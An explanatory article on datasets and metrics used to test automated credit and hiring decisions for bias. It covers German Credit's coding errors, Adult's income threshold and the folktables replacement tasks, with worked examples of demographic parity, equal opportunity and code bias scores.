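# Datasets for testing bias in credit and hiring decisions, and how their attributes shape what is measured

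## What fairness test datasets contain and how bias is measured with them

A fairness test dataset is a table of data about people that researchers use to check whether automated decisions, such as loan approvals, job offers or insurance prices, treat some groups worse than others. Each row describes one person, and each column holds one attribute, such as age, income or sex. Most tables also have a column for the outcome a model should predict, such as whether the person repaid a loan. For a long time, researchers used these tables mainly to train and compare statistical classifiers. Since about 2023, they have also used them to test large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, both for assessing applicants directly and for writing software that assesses them.

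A dataset's columns limit what a fairness test can find. A table without a column for religion, for example, cannot reveal religious discrimination. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 publications. They argue that the standard datasets lead researchers to study whichever personal characteristics are easiest to access.

### The parts of a dataset

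Suppose a bank keeps records of four past borrowers. The people and figures here are fictitious.

| Applicant | Sex | Income | Working hours | Favourite colour | Repaid the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Woman | 52,000 | Part-time | Green | Yes |
| Bea | Woman | 24,000 | Part-time | Blue | No |
| Carl | Man | 48,000 | Full-time | Red | Yes |
| Dan | Man | 45,000 | Full-time | Green | Yes |

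Sex is a sensitive attribute, meaning a personal characteristic whose use in a decision the law restricts or many people consider unfair. Income and working hours are neutral attributes, which a lender might ordinarily use to decide. Favourite colour is an irrelevant attribute, which should have no bearing on the decision. Real loan records don't include it, so researchers add it to test whether a system ignores it. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, added an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number to each of seven datasets for this purpose.

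The last column is the label, the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the favourable label, which here is 50% for the women and 100% for the men.

Every part-time worker in the table is a woman and every full-time worker is a man, so a program given a person's working hours is in effect also given their sex. An attribute that looks neutral but carries such information is called a proxy. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the American zip code, which can stand in for race.

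Researchers decide which columns to treat as sensitive, and they do not always agree. For the Adult dataset, a table of US census respondents, *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts education and occupation as sensitive, while Bui and colleagues list both as non-sensitive.

### Three ways to test with it

The traditional test needs every part of the table. A researcher trains a classifier on some of the rows, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and compares the predictions for women with those for men. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a comparison of methods for reducing bias, still uses this test. It pairs each of three datasets (on income, reoffending and credit) with two sensitive attributes, giving six test tasks.

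A language model can judge an applicant without any such training. The researcher writes a row out as text, asks for a decision, then changes the sensitive attribute and asks again. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) made three versions of each of the 1,000 applicant profiles in the South German Credit dataset, with gender set to female, male or unknown, and had a model rate each version as a good or bad credit risk. In hiring tests, the applicant's name often signals the attribute instead. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran 24,024 paired postings through each of fourteen language models, following earlier field experiments in which economists sent employers matched résumés under different names.

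These tests don't need a label for whether an applicant would have repaid, because they compare two answers about the same profile. They can also detect differences too small to change a decision. In its mortgage test, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) restricts the model to answering A (approve) or B (deny) and records the gap between its internal scores for the two letters. That gap can differ between Black and White applicants with similar credit scores even when both get the loan.

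The third method drops the rows as well. The researcher gives a language model a task and a list of column names and asks it to write a program to make the decision. The program may be a handful of if-then rules or a machine-learning pipeline, which loads data, selects attributes and trains a predictor on them. The researcher then checks which attributes the decision uses. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical failure, in which a function for picking people suited to journalism accepts journalism majors unless they are transgender.

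Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the measured rate of bias. The prompts of Huang and colleagues let the model choose which of the listed attributes to use. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the rate of bias is high when a prompt implies that the function must take every listed attribute as an input, and lower for some sensitive attributes when the model can choose.

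### The measures, on four small programs

Imagine that a language model has produced four programs for the bank.

- The *income rule* approves anyone who earns at least 40,000.
- The *two-threshold rule* approves men who earn at least 46,000 and women who earn at least 50,000.
- The *hours rule* approves anyone who works full-time.
- The *trained tree* is a pipeline that takes sex and income as inputs and fits a decision tree to the four rows. One cut on income, at 34,500, already separates the borrowers who repaid from the one who did not, so the finished tree never consults sex.

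**Fairness through unawareness**, the simplest standard, requires that a decision system not take sensitive attributes as inputs. The income rule and the hours rule meet it, and the other two programs do not. Yet the hours rule still turns down both women and accepts both men, which illustrates the usual complaint against unawareness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls the idea ineffective because other columns so often encode the sensitive attribute.

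**Demographic parity** holds when the rate of favourable decisions is the same in every group. The demographic parity difference measures the departure from it. With $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $S$ for sex,

$$\text{DPD} = \left|\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=\text{woman}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=\text{man})\,\right|$$

The income rule approves one of two women and both men, so its difference is |0.5 − 1| = 0.5. Le Quy and colleagues keep the sign instead of taking the absolute value, which shows which group is approved less often. For more than two groups, Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a Python library of such measures, defines the difference as the highest approval rate minus the lowest.

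**Equal opportunity** restricts the comparison to people whose true label $Y$ is favourable, in this case those who repaid:

$$\text{EOD} = \left|\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=\text{woman}, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=\text{man}, Y=1)\,\right|$$

The income rule approves Ana, the only woman who repaid, and Carl and Dan, the men who repaid. The equal opportunity difference is therefore |1 − 1| = 0, although the same rule scored 0.5 on the previous measure. Equalized odds is stricter because it also compares approval rates among people who did not repay. It cannot be computed on this table because no man defaulted, and small groups in real datasets can cause the same problem.

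The disagreement over the income rule arises because the rule predicts the label perfectly, and a perfect predictor's demographic parity difference always equals the gap between the two base rates. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in demographic parity, since the criterion rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. They also object that demographic parity is too easy to satisfy. A bank that approved Bea and Carl and rejected Ana and Dan would have a difference of zero, although the woman it approved was the one who could not repay.

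Their argument depends on trusting the label. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) points out that the recorded outcome may itself contain past discrimination. If Bea defaulted because an earlier lender charged women higher interest, a program that matches the label perfectly reproduces that lender's unfairness, yet its equal opportunity difference is still zero. According to similar guidance from Fairlearn, demographic parity may suit data with known biases, and equal opportunity may suit data whose history is reliable. Deciding which applies requires a judgement about the world that cannot be calculated from the table.

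**The counterfactual test** looks at one person at a time. Write $A$ for all of a person's other attributes and $s_1$, $s_2$ for two values of the sensitive one. A program passes if

$$\text{Func}(A, s_1) = \text{Func}(A, s_2)$$

for every person and every pair of values. Huang and colleagues use this as their definition of an unbiased function. The two-threshold rule fails it: Carl, with 48,000, gets a loan as a man and would not get one as a woman. Changing the sex of Ana, Bea or Dan alters nothing, however, so a tester who happened to leave Carl out would have passed the program. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, avoid running programs for this reason. Their software reads the code and looks for conditions on a sensitive attribute that raise or lower a score by different amounts for different groups.

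Here are the results for all four programs.

| Program | Leaves sex out of its inputs | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Same decision after a change of sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Two-threshold rule | No | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Hours rule | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Trained tree | No | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The two-threshold rule sets a higher threshold for women, yet it has perfect demographic parity because one woman and one man clear their respective thresholds. An auditor who saw only the approval rates would therefore find no disparity. The equal opportunity difference favors women, because the rule approves every woman who repaid but only half of the men who did.

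The hours rule, by contrast, passes the counterfactual test but produces the largest possible gaps between groups. For such cases, Kusner and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, counterfactual fairness, which changes the sensitive attribute and everything it causes. If women in this town work part-time because child care falls to them, then a male Ana might have worked full-time, and the hours rule would have approved him. Applying this criterion requires a causal model of how the attributes affect one another, which the table does not contain. The income rule may also fail this criterion if sex affects pay.

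**The Code Bias Score** summarises many generated programs in one number:

$$\text{CBS} = \frac{N_b}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of programs and $N_b$ the number that count as biased. Everything turns on what counts. Huang and colleagues count a program if its output changes with the sensitive attribute, which catches only the two-threshold rule and gives 1/4, or 25%. Bui and colleagues compute a separate score for each sensitive attribute and count a program if that attribute is among the inputs that influence its prediction. In a pipeline this means the attributes on which the predictor trains, so the trained tree counts as well and the score for sex is 2/4, or 50%. They accept that a model with a sensitive input may turn out to make unbiased predictions, depending on its training data, and they describe their score as a measure of risk. Running every pipeline and training every model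 would be expensive. Neither version catches the hours rule.

The denominator also varies between papers. Rabbi and colleagues divide by the number of programs that run without error, so if the income rule crashed, the 25% would become 33% even though no one was treated differently. Because a language model can write a different program each time, Huang and colleagues also report the share of prompts that yield a biased program at least once in several runs. For GPT-4-turbo and age, that share was 84.13% over five runs, against 52.10% for a single run. Code Bias Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking how each team counted.

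Group measures are the most common in practice. Of the 95 studies in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), 25 used demographic parity or a close variant, 24 used equal opportunity, and only two used counterfactual fairness. Improving the result on one measure may worsen it on another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that, in experiments on four standard datasets, existing methods for reducing bias mostly moved unfairness from one measure to another.

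### How a few datasets came to dominate

Fairness researchers had many datasets to choose from but often used the same few. *Algorithmic fairness datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to June 2021 and documented 226 datasets. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. COMPAS covers US criminal defendants and includes the scores that a commercial program gave them for their risk of reoffending. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. More than 100 datasets appeared only once, in part because some were not public.

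The Adult dataset predates research on algorithmic fairness. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public repository in 1996 as a general benchmark for machine-learning algorithms, with the task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was free, recorded sex and race, and had a yes-or-no label. Once enough papers had reported results on it, other researchers had good reason to use it so they could compare their results. Simson and colleagues call this a vicious cycle. Fabris and colleagues doubted that any of the three leading datasets was suitable as a general-purpose test, citing contrived tasks, noisy data, coding mistakes and the age of the data.

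Datasets used to test classifiers for bias are still used to test language models. When Bui and colleagues tested language models on writing code in 2026, their seven datasets included Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, although the models saw only the column names. For German Credit, the researchers added race and sex to the list of names.

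## How credit scoring datasets were built

German Credit describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany, most likely Hypo Bank, made between 1973 and 1975. According to Fabris and colleagues, Walter Häußler first used the records in the late 1970s, in a doctoral thesis on automating credit decisions. They became public in November 1994 through the dataset repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI).

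Each row has 20 predictors, including the borrower's checking account balance, the purpose and length of the loan, employment, housing and age. One column combines sex with marital status. The label classes 700 loans as good, meaning the borrower paid every instalment on time, and 300 as bad, which can mean anything from a late payment to a default. A model trained on this label therefore predicts repayment problems of any kind rather than the bank's losses.

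### Borrowers the bank had already accepted

The table includes only people a bank clerk had judged creditworthy, so nobody knows whether those the bank turned away would have repaid. Häußler considered a representative sample impractical because the bank would have had to lend to everyone who applied.

A dataset that includes only accepted applicants can hide bias in who was accepted. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 70 of each would repay. A clerk who is stricter with women accepts 80 men, of whom 64 repay, and 40 women, of whom 36 repay. In the resulting table, the base rate of repayment is 80% for men and 90% for women, so women look like safer borrowers. The table omits the applicants he rejected, who include 34 women and six men who would have repaid. A program that approved everyone in the table would have an equal opportunity difference of zero.

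Fabris and colleagues add that the selection matters less if a program is meant to judge applicants whom a clerk has already screened. Researchers can use German Credit to test that second decision, but not to learn whom a bank refuses at the initial screening.

### Why three loans in ten are bad

UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data, describes the table as a stratified sample "with bad credits heavily oversampled". Whoever drew the sample wanted the two classes closer in size, which makes a classifier easier to train. The 30% share of bad credits therefore doesn't show how often the bank's borrowers failed to pay.

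Oversampling also changes the gaps between groups. Suppose a bank has 10,000 male and 10,000 female borrowers, and 4% of the men and 6% of the women are bad risks. A researcher keeps all the bad loans and a random one in eight of the good ones.

| | Bad loans | Good loans kept | Share bad before | Share bad after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 1,200 | 4% | 25% |
| Women | 600 | 1,175 | 6% | 34% |

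About 30% of the sample are now bad payers, as in German Credit. The gap between men and women in the share of bad payers has grown from 2 percentage points to almost 9, although the researcher treated both sexes alike. The ratio of the two shares has shrunk from 1.5 to 1.35. A perfect predictor's demographic parity difference equals the gap in shares, so it would grow by the same amount. A fixed rule's equal opportunity difference would stay about the same, because it depends only on good payers, whom the researcher sampled at random.

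Rebalancing by both group and label, rather than by label alone as in German Credit, can make a gap between groups look smaller. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* tested language models on samples of the Adult data with equal numbers in each combination of group and income class, which removed the difference in base rates between groups. The average demographic parity difference was 138% higher on samples that kept the natural proportions.

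Predicted risks need correcting too. If the true share of bad loans is $\pi$, a model trained on the table overstates the odds of a bad loan, and the correction is

$$\text{true odds} = \text{predicted odds} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{0.3/0.7}$$

If 5% of the bank's loans really went bad, a borrower with a predicted risk of 50% would have a true risk of about 11%.

The class balance also affects which programs look accurate. A program that approves everyone is correct for about 70% of the borrowers and approves every group at the same rate. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the original release, specifies that approving a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. If refusing a good borrower costs 1, approving everyone costs 1,500 and refusing everyone costs 700.

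Experiments that report plain accuracy lack this safeguard. Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, compared ordinary classifiers with bias-reduction methods. On German Credit, they singled out one method for its perfect scores on five of seven fairness measures. Its accuracy was 69.7% and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good and on bad borrowers, was 50%, which are the scores a program would get by approving everyone.

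### The code that mixes men and women

*South German Credit Data*, a 2019 report by the statistician Ulrike Grömping, showed that the documentation released in 1994 was wrong about several columns. The most serious error for fairness research concerns the column that combines sex and marital status.

| Code | Meaning in the 1994 documentation | Corrected meaning | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men | 50 |
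| 2 | Divorced, separated or married women | Women who are or were married, and single men | 310 |
| 3 | Single men | Married or widowed men | 548 |
| 4 | Married or widowed men | Single women | 92 |

Researchers who followed the 1994 documentation counted 310 women and 690 men. The 310 counted as women included an unknown number of single men, and the 690 counted as men included 92 single women, the only borrowers in the table who are certain to be female. The true number of women could be anywhere from 92 to 402. The classification of widows is also uncertain, because the code table lists them under none of the female categories.

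The mixture can hide a gap or create one. Suppose two banks each use a program to decide on 1,000 applicants, with the following invented results.

| Applicants | Code | Number | Approved at bank A | Approved at bank B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married men | 3 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Single men | 2 | 200 | 160 | 120 |
| Women who are or were married | 2 | 200 | 120 | 160 |
| Single women | 4 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

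Bank A approves 80% of men and 60% of women, a gap of 20 points. Bank B approves 74% of men and 73% of women, a gap of 1 point, because its program favours married people of either sex.

A researcher with the 1994 documentation sees only the codes. Each bank approved 280 of its 400 applicants with code 2, a rate of 70% for "women", and 460 of its 600 applicants with codes 3 and 4, a rate of 77% for "men". The measured gap at both banks is just under 7 percentage points. Because the records are identical, no statistical method can distinguish the two banks using these codes.

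Something similar may lie behind the sex gap in the real data. Counted by code, 109 of the 310 supposed women (35%) had bad loans, compared with 191 of the 690 supposed men (28%), a gap of more than 7 points. Among borrowers whose sex is certain, however, 25 of the 92 women (27%) and 166 of the 598 men (28%) had bad loans. The apparent gap comes entirely from code 2, which mixes women and men. This does not prove that women and men repaid equally often, because the women in code 2 may have differed from the single women. Restricting the analysis to borrowers whose sex is certain would not settle the question either, because it would compare single women with men who are or were married, and any difference could be due to marital status.

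### The foreign workers and the empty accounts

The 1994 documentation also reversed the codes for foreign workers, which implies that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a regional German bank were German. Fabris and colleagues point out that the reversal doesn't alter a classifier's numerical results. The classifier learns how each code relates to repayment, whatever the code stands for. The error matters when a person tries to explain the results.

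The error also matters when a language model judges the applicants, because the prompt may state in words that a borrower is a foreign worker. Prompts based on the old documentation would give the wrong foreign-worker status for nearly every applicant.

The account columns have a similar error. In the old documentation, the last code for checking accounts means that the borrower has none, and the last code for savings means "unknown/ no savings account". In the corrected documentation, these codes mark the highest balances, at least 200 marks in checking and at least 1,000 marks in savings.

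### How later copies carry the errors forward

Some researchers kept using the sex column after the correction. Fabris and colleagues cite eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that treated sex as a sensitive attribute in German Credit.

Simplified copies make the error harder to notice. One popular version keeps nine attributes and the label. According to the description on *German-Credit-Risk*, a page on the dataset-sharing site OpenML, the version's author found the original codes almost impossible to understand and wrote a short script to produce a readable file. The script dropped several columns that the author thought unimportant or obscurely described. The listing for the same columns on OpenML (2024) shows a column named "Sex" with two values and no missing data. The original data record sex only in the combined column, so these values must come from the faulty documentation. The file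 includes no warning that some people listed as women may be men.

The copy also has 394 blanks for checking accounts and 183 for savings, although the original has no missing cells. The blanks evidently replace the codes for "no account", which actually belong to the borrowers with the largest balances. A program that treats a blank as a sign of poverty would therefore penalise those borrowers.

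Another copy, Hugging Face's *german credit from r*, has a separate "Gender" column with a different mistake. It lists the first borrower, a 67-year-old with a loan for a radio or television, as female. In the 1994 file that borrower has code 3, which means a man in both versions of the documentation. The second borrower, who has the mixed code 2, is listed as male. The copy seems to have swapped the two labels in addition to the original error.

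Recent studies use different versions of the data, and how much the coding error matters depends on the kind of test. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues used the uncorrected data to compare approval rates by sex, so the error affects their results directly. The sex with the higher approval rate also varied across their four ordinary classifiers. A decision tree approved borrowers coded as men more often, by 4.9 percentage points, while a neural network approved those coded as women more often, by 6.7. The test set had only 300 borrowers, about 90 of them coded as women, so chance alone could easily produce gaps of that size.

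*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* used the nine-attribute version. The paper cites Fabris and colleagues but does not mention the coding error when it describes the data or discusses validity. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, wrote programs for assessing credit risk. The Code Bias Score for sex was 0.62 when the prompt required every attribute and 0.21 when the model could choose among them. The paper concludes that sex influences the programs' decisions despite having no legitimate role in them.

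That conclusion holds despite the error because the researchers used a counterfactual test, so the sex originally recorded for each borrower made no difference. The misread bank balances could still affect the score, because they change which profiles are close enough to a threshold for sex to change the decision.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* used the corrected release and also overwrote gender. It lists "unknown" among the marital statuses, apparently for the mixed code. Three of its four language models rated women 0.7 to 1.8 points less likely than men to be a bad risk, and the fourth, which was adapted to finance, rated them 1.1 points more likely. The researchers also shifted the models' internal activity associated with gender. All four models then rated the male direction as riskier, by 1.2 to 5.1 points.

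Even in the corrected release, the loan amounts are not the original figures. According to the documentation, they were transformed before publication in a way that preserved their order, and the originals are lost. This doesn't affect a decision tree, which uses only the order, but an amount given to a language model "in DM" may be one the bank never lent.

Bui and colleagues avoided the combined-column problem because they gave their models only attribute names. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* used a 30,000-row credit table instead of German Credit. This table appears to be the Taiwanese one described below.

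### What other credit datasets can test

No public credit dataset, including German Credit and its alternatives, combines data on refused applicants, records of later repayment and reliable sensitive attributes.

| Dataset | Rows | Sensitive attributes | Label | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Age, foreign worker; sex not recoverable | Kept to the contract | 70% good, by design |
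| Taiwanese card clients | 30,000 | Sex, age, education, marital status | Default in the next month | 22% default |
| PAKDD | 50,000 | Sex, age, marital status | Bad credit | Probably 26% bad |
| Credit approval | 690 | Sex, age | Application approved | 45% approved |
| US mortgage disclosure records | Millions a year | Race, ethnicity, sex, age | Lender's decision | Varies; most decisions are approvals |
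| Bank Account Fraud | Six tables of 1,000,000 | Age, income, employment status | Fraudulent application | About 1% fraud |

The Taiwanese data cover credit card customers in October 2005. Because they record sex in its own column and are large enough to measure small gaps, researchers can use them to test whether a model predicts default equally well for male and female cardholders. Like German Credit, they include only people whom a lender had accepted, and they have no column for race.

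They also leave little bias for a mitigation method to remove. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, ordinary classifiers had a demographic parity difference of only 2.1 points between the sexes on its credit table, compared with 18.1 on Adult and 28.4 on COMPAS. Eight methods for reducing bias lowered the 2.1 to an average of 1.2. The table reveals more when it is used to test a language model. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, produced a gap of 8.7 points when it judged the same kind of customer without examples, so most of that gap came from the model and not from the recorded outcomes.

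**The PAKDD data** come from a 2009 competition at the Pacific-Asia Conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues report 2.83 bad customers for each good one, but the ratio is probably reversed, since that failure rate would be extraordinary for a lender. They had 38,896 rows left after removing incomplete ones.

Despite its size, this table shows little about fairness. None of the methods tested reached a balanced accuracy above 53%, barely better than guessing. AdaFair, a method that adjusts for bias during training, had the best results on six of nine measures, including a demographic parity difference of zero. But its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%, which again suggests that it gave everyone the same answer. If the attributes hardly predict the label, equal treatment is easy to achieve and shows little about how a method would handle attributes that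 do predict it.

**Credit approval**, also known as the Australian credit approval dataset, has 690 rows, fewer than German Credit. It includes rejected applications, and its label records whether each application was approved. A model trained on it learns to imitate the people who made those decisions, including any prejudice they had. Researchers can use the dataset to find unequal approval rates, but not to check whether the applicants deserved approval.

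**US mortgage disclosure records** have the same kind of label but cover vastly more applications. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most mortgage lenders to report the applications they receive and the outcome of each. The public files include refusals and, unlike the other tables here, applicants' race and ethnicity, which makes them the best of these sources for measuring who gets refused. Some tests of language models also use mortgage applications as their setting.

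The files contain no information about borrowers after the decision, so a researcher can calculate a demographic parity difference from them but not an equal opportunity difference based on repayment. The public version also omits credit scores. If two groups with similar incomes have different approval rates, the lender may have discriminated, or it may have relied on scores that the researcher cannot see. Those scores may reflect earlier discrimination, which the researcher also cannot detect from the records.

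**The Bank Account Fraud suite**, introduced in *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022), covers a problem related to credit scoring. Its label marks fraudulent applications to open a bank account, so it contains no information about loan repayment. The researchers trained a generative model on a bank's real applications and used it to produce artificial ones, which protects the applicants' privacy.

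The six tables differ in controlled ways. For example, the age groups are more unequal in size in one variant, and their fraud rates are further apart in another. This lets a researcher check whether a method for reducing bias responds to a known cause, which is impossible with German Credit. The suite has no columns for sex or race, and its makers chose the biases in its variants. Only about 1% of applications are fraudulent, so a program that never flags anyone is about 99% accurate. It is more useful to compare the share of honest applicants in each group that the program wrongly flags.

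## How employment and income datasets were built

Hiring research has no counterpart to the US mortgage files, which record millions of refusals along with each applicant's race. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) compares nine collections of CVs and biographies and lists only two as public. One holds about 24,000 résumés from the careers site LiveCareer and has no demographic attributes. The other holds 230,000 CVs from the Ukrainian job site Djinni. Its texts mention age, gender and religion, but all come from the IT sector. The comparison lists no employer decisions for either dataset.

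CVs contain a lot of personal information, and employers have little reason to publish evidence of whom they rejected. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, note that hiring models and their training data usually stay private for legal or corporate reasons. Researchers occasionally gain access to company records, in one case covering 4 million real applications. Even complete records would not show how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so researchers could compare rejection rates but not calculate an equal opportunity difference based on job performance.

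Most tests therefore rely on data from some other part of working life, such as pay, employment status or resignations, or on invented candidates. Even real data from the hiring process may lack the attribute being tested. *FairJob* (Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone, 2024) provides data on job advertising, a stage before anyone applies. Its creators had no access to users' gender, so the dataset includes an estimate instead. Errors in such an estimate usually shrink the measured gap. Suppose two groups are equal in size, the estimate is right for 80% of each, and its errors are unrelated to the outcome. A true gap of 10 percentage points would then appear as 6.

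### What Adult records

Each of Adult's 48,842 rows describes a person who answered the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey in March 1994. Fourteen columns cover attributes such as age, education and occupation, and the label marks incomes above $50,000. The table contains no employers, applications or decisions, so fairness tests on Adult treat a prediction of high income as the favourable decision. Differences between groups in the share of people earning above $50,000 reflect the American labour market of 1994, including any discrimination that affected pay.

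The published table shows only whether each person's income was above $50,000. To recover the actual incomes, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) went back to the survey files for *Retiring Adult*. Adult's documentation named its source only as the "1994 Census database", so they had to match its columns to more than 400 candidate variables in the survey. They generally accepted a variable only if every row of Adult had an exact counterpart in the survey. They matched 13 of the 15 columns this way, including the label. The native-country column also matched after they recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown".

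The remaining column, "fnlwgt", had no exact match. It is a weight that the Census Bureau calculates to make the sample represent the US population, so it is not a characteristic of the person. The rebuilt table has 49,531 people, slightly more than the original, and gives their incomes in dollars.

The rebuilt data help explain why a standard logistic regression trained on Adult is more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than overall (85%), although models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. The cause is the $50,000 income threshold, which was well above the 1994 US median of $26,000 and fell at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that predicted a low income for everyone would be correct for roughly those percentages of each group.

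| Group | Accuracy when predicting low income for everyone | Accuracy of logistic regression | Share of errors the regression removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | About 38% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | About 28% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | About 34% |

The regression beats the trivial program by 9 points overall, but by less than 4 points for Black people or for women. Most of its accuracy on these groups comes from how few of their members have high incomes.

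A model can also be accurate about a group while missing many of its high earners. Ding and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, on the rebuilt data. It correctly identified 58.0% of the White people who earned more than $50,000 but only 46.5% of the Black people who did. This equal opportunity difference of 11.5 points disadvantages Black people, the group for which the simpler model had looked unusually accurate.

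### Moving the threshold

The threshold affects the measured gap even if nobody's income changes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the following incomes, and a program predicts perfectly who is above each threshold.

| Threshold | Men above | Women above | Demographic parity difference | Highest accuracy possible with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90 | 80 | 10 points | 95% |
| $25,000 | 65 | 35 | 30 points | 85% |
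| $50,000 | 30 | 11 | 19 points | 90.5% |
| $100,000 | 4 | 1 | 3 points | 98.5% |

The gap is small at both extremes, where almost everyone or almost no one is above the threshold, and widest near the middle of the income range. The last column shows how many of the program's 200 predictions would have to change to close the gap. At $25,000, at least 30 would have to change, and each change would introduce an error. At $50,000, only 19 would have to change.

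Ding and colleagues ran the real version of this experiment with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000, training a new model for each. Accuracy, the demographic parity difference and the equal opportunity difference all varied substantially. They then applied three methods for reducing bias, each of which acts at a different stage:

- Learning fair representations, or LFR, transforms the data before training so that group membership has less influence.
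- Exponentiated gradient, or ExpGrad, adds a fairness constraint to the training itself.
- Threshold adjustment, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, leaves the trained model alone and changes the cut-off scores for each group.

Achieving equal rates reduced accuracy significantly more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000, the same pattern as in the invented table. A researcher who tested only on Adult would therefore underestimate how much accuracy these methods lose at more ordinary incomes. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage LFR, because the researchers tuned its settings at $50,000 and kept them for the other thresholds.

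When ExpGrad enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity difference also grew steadily as the income threshold rose. Two researchers could therefore test the same method on the same people and disagree about whether it harms equal opportunity, only because they defined a high income differently.

At high thresholds, the equal opportunity difference also becomes unreliable because it depends on so few people. In the invented table, only one woman earns more than $100,000, so the measured rate for women is either 0% or 100%, depending on the prediction for her. The real data had more high earners, but the margins of error were still too wide to compare the methods meaningfully.

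### The replacement tasks

Ding and colleagues also released *folktables*, a Python package that builds prediction tasks from a larger census source, the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and the law requires them to respond. The package offers five ready-made tasks for each US state and Puerto Rico, for the years 2014 to 2018. All five include age, race and sex.

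| Task | Label | People included | Rows, 2018 | Accuracy of one answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, in work, income above $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% |
| ACSEmployment | Civilian, employed and at work | Aged 17 to 89 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year earlier | Aged 19 to 34 | 620,937 | 73.6% |
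| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Over 16 and employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% |

ACSIncome is the direct substitute for Adult. Its income threshold is $50,000 by default, but users can change it. The gaps between groups are large enough to show differences between bias-reduction methods, unlike those in the Taiwanese credit card data. On the nationwide data, an ordinary model predicted high incomes for White people at a rate 17.7 percentage points higher than for Black people. Adjusting the model's decision thresholds reduced that gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. LFR reduced the gap only to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 3.0 points.

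The equal opportunity difference between White and Black people was larger in the newer data, at 14.8 points on ACSIncome for 2018 against 11.5 on the rebuilt Adult. Ding and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to persistent social inequality, but their threshold experiment suggests another possible cause. Incomes rose between 1994 and 2018, so $50,000 moved from about the 76th percentile to about the 63rd among the people each table includes. Some of the increase in disparity may come from that shift, and a comparison at equal percentiles would show how much.

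The rules for whom to include can matter as much as the income threshold. Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022), in *Smallset Timelines*, prepared the 2015 income data for California in several ways. With the standard filters, 43.8% of women were above a $36,000 threshold. When the researchers put back people who had not worked or had reported little or no income, reasoning that they too were valid cases for an income prediction, the share fell to 29.4%. Two studies could therefore both report using "ACSIncome at $36,000" and have very different base rates.

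The label in ACSEmployment has little to do with an employer's hiring decision. The survey sorts people into six employment categories, and the task counts only one of them, civilians at work, as employed. Soldiers count as not employed, and so do civilians absent from their jobs, which would include someone on parental leave. People looking for work, students, retired people and parents who stay at home get the same label.

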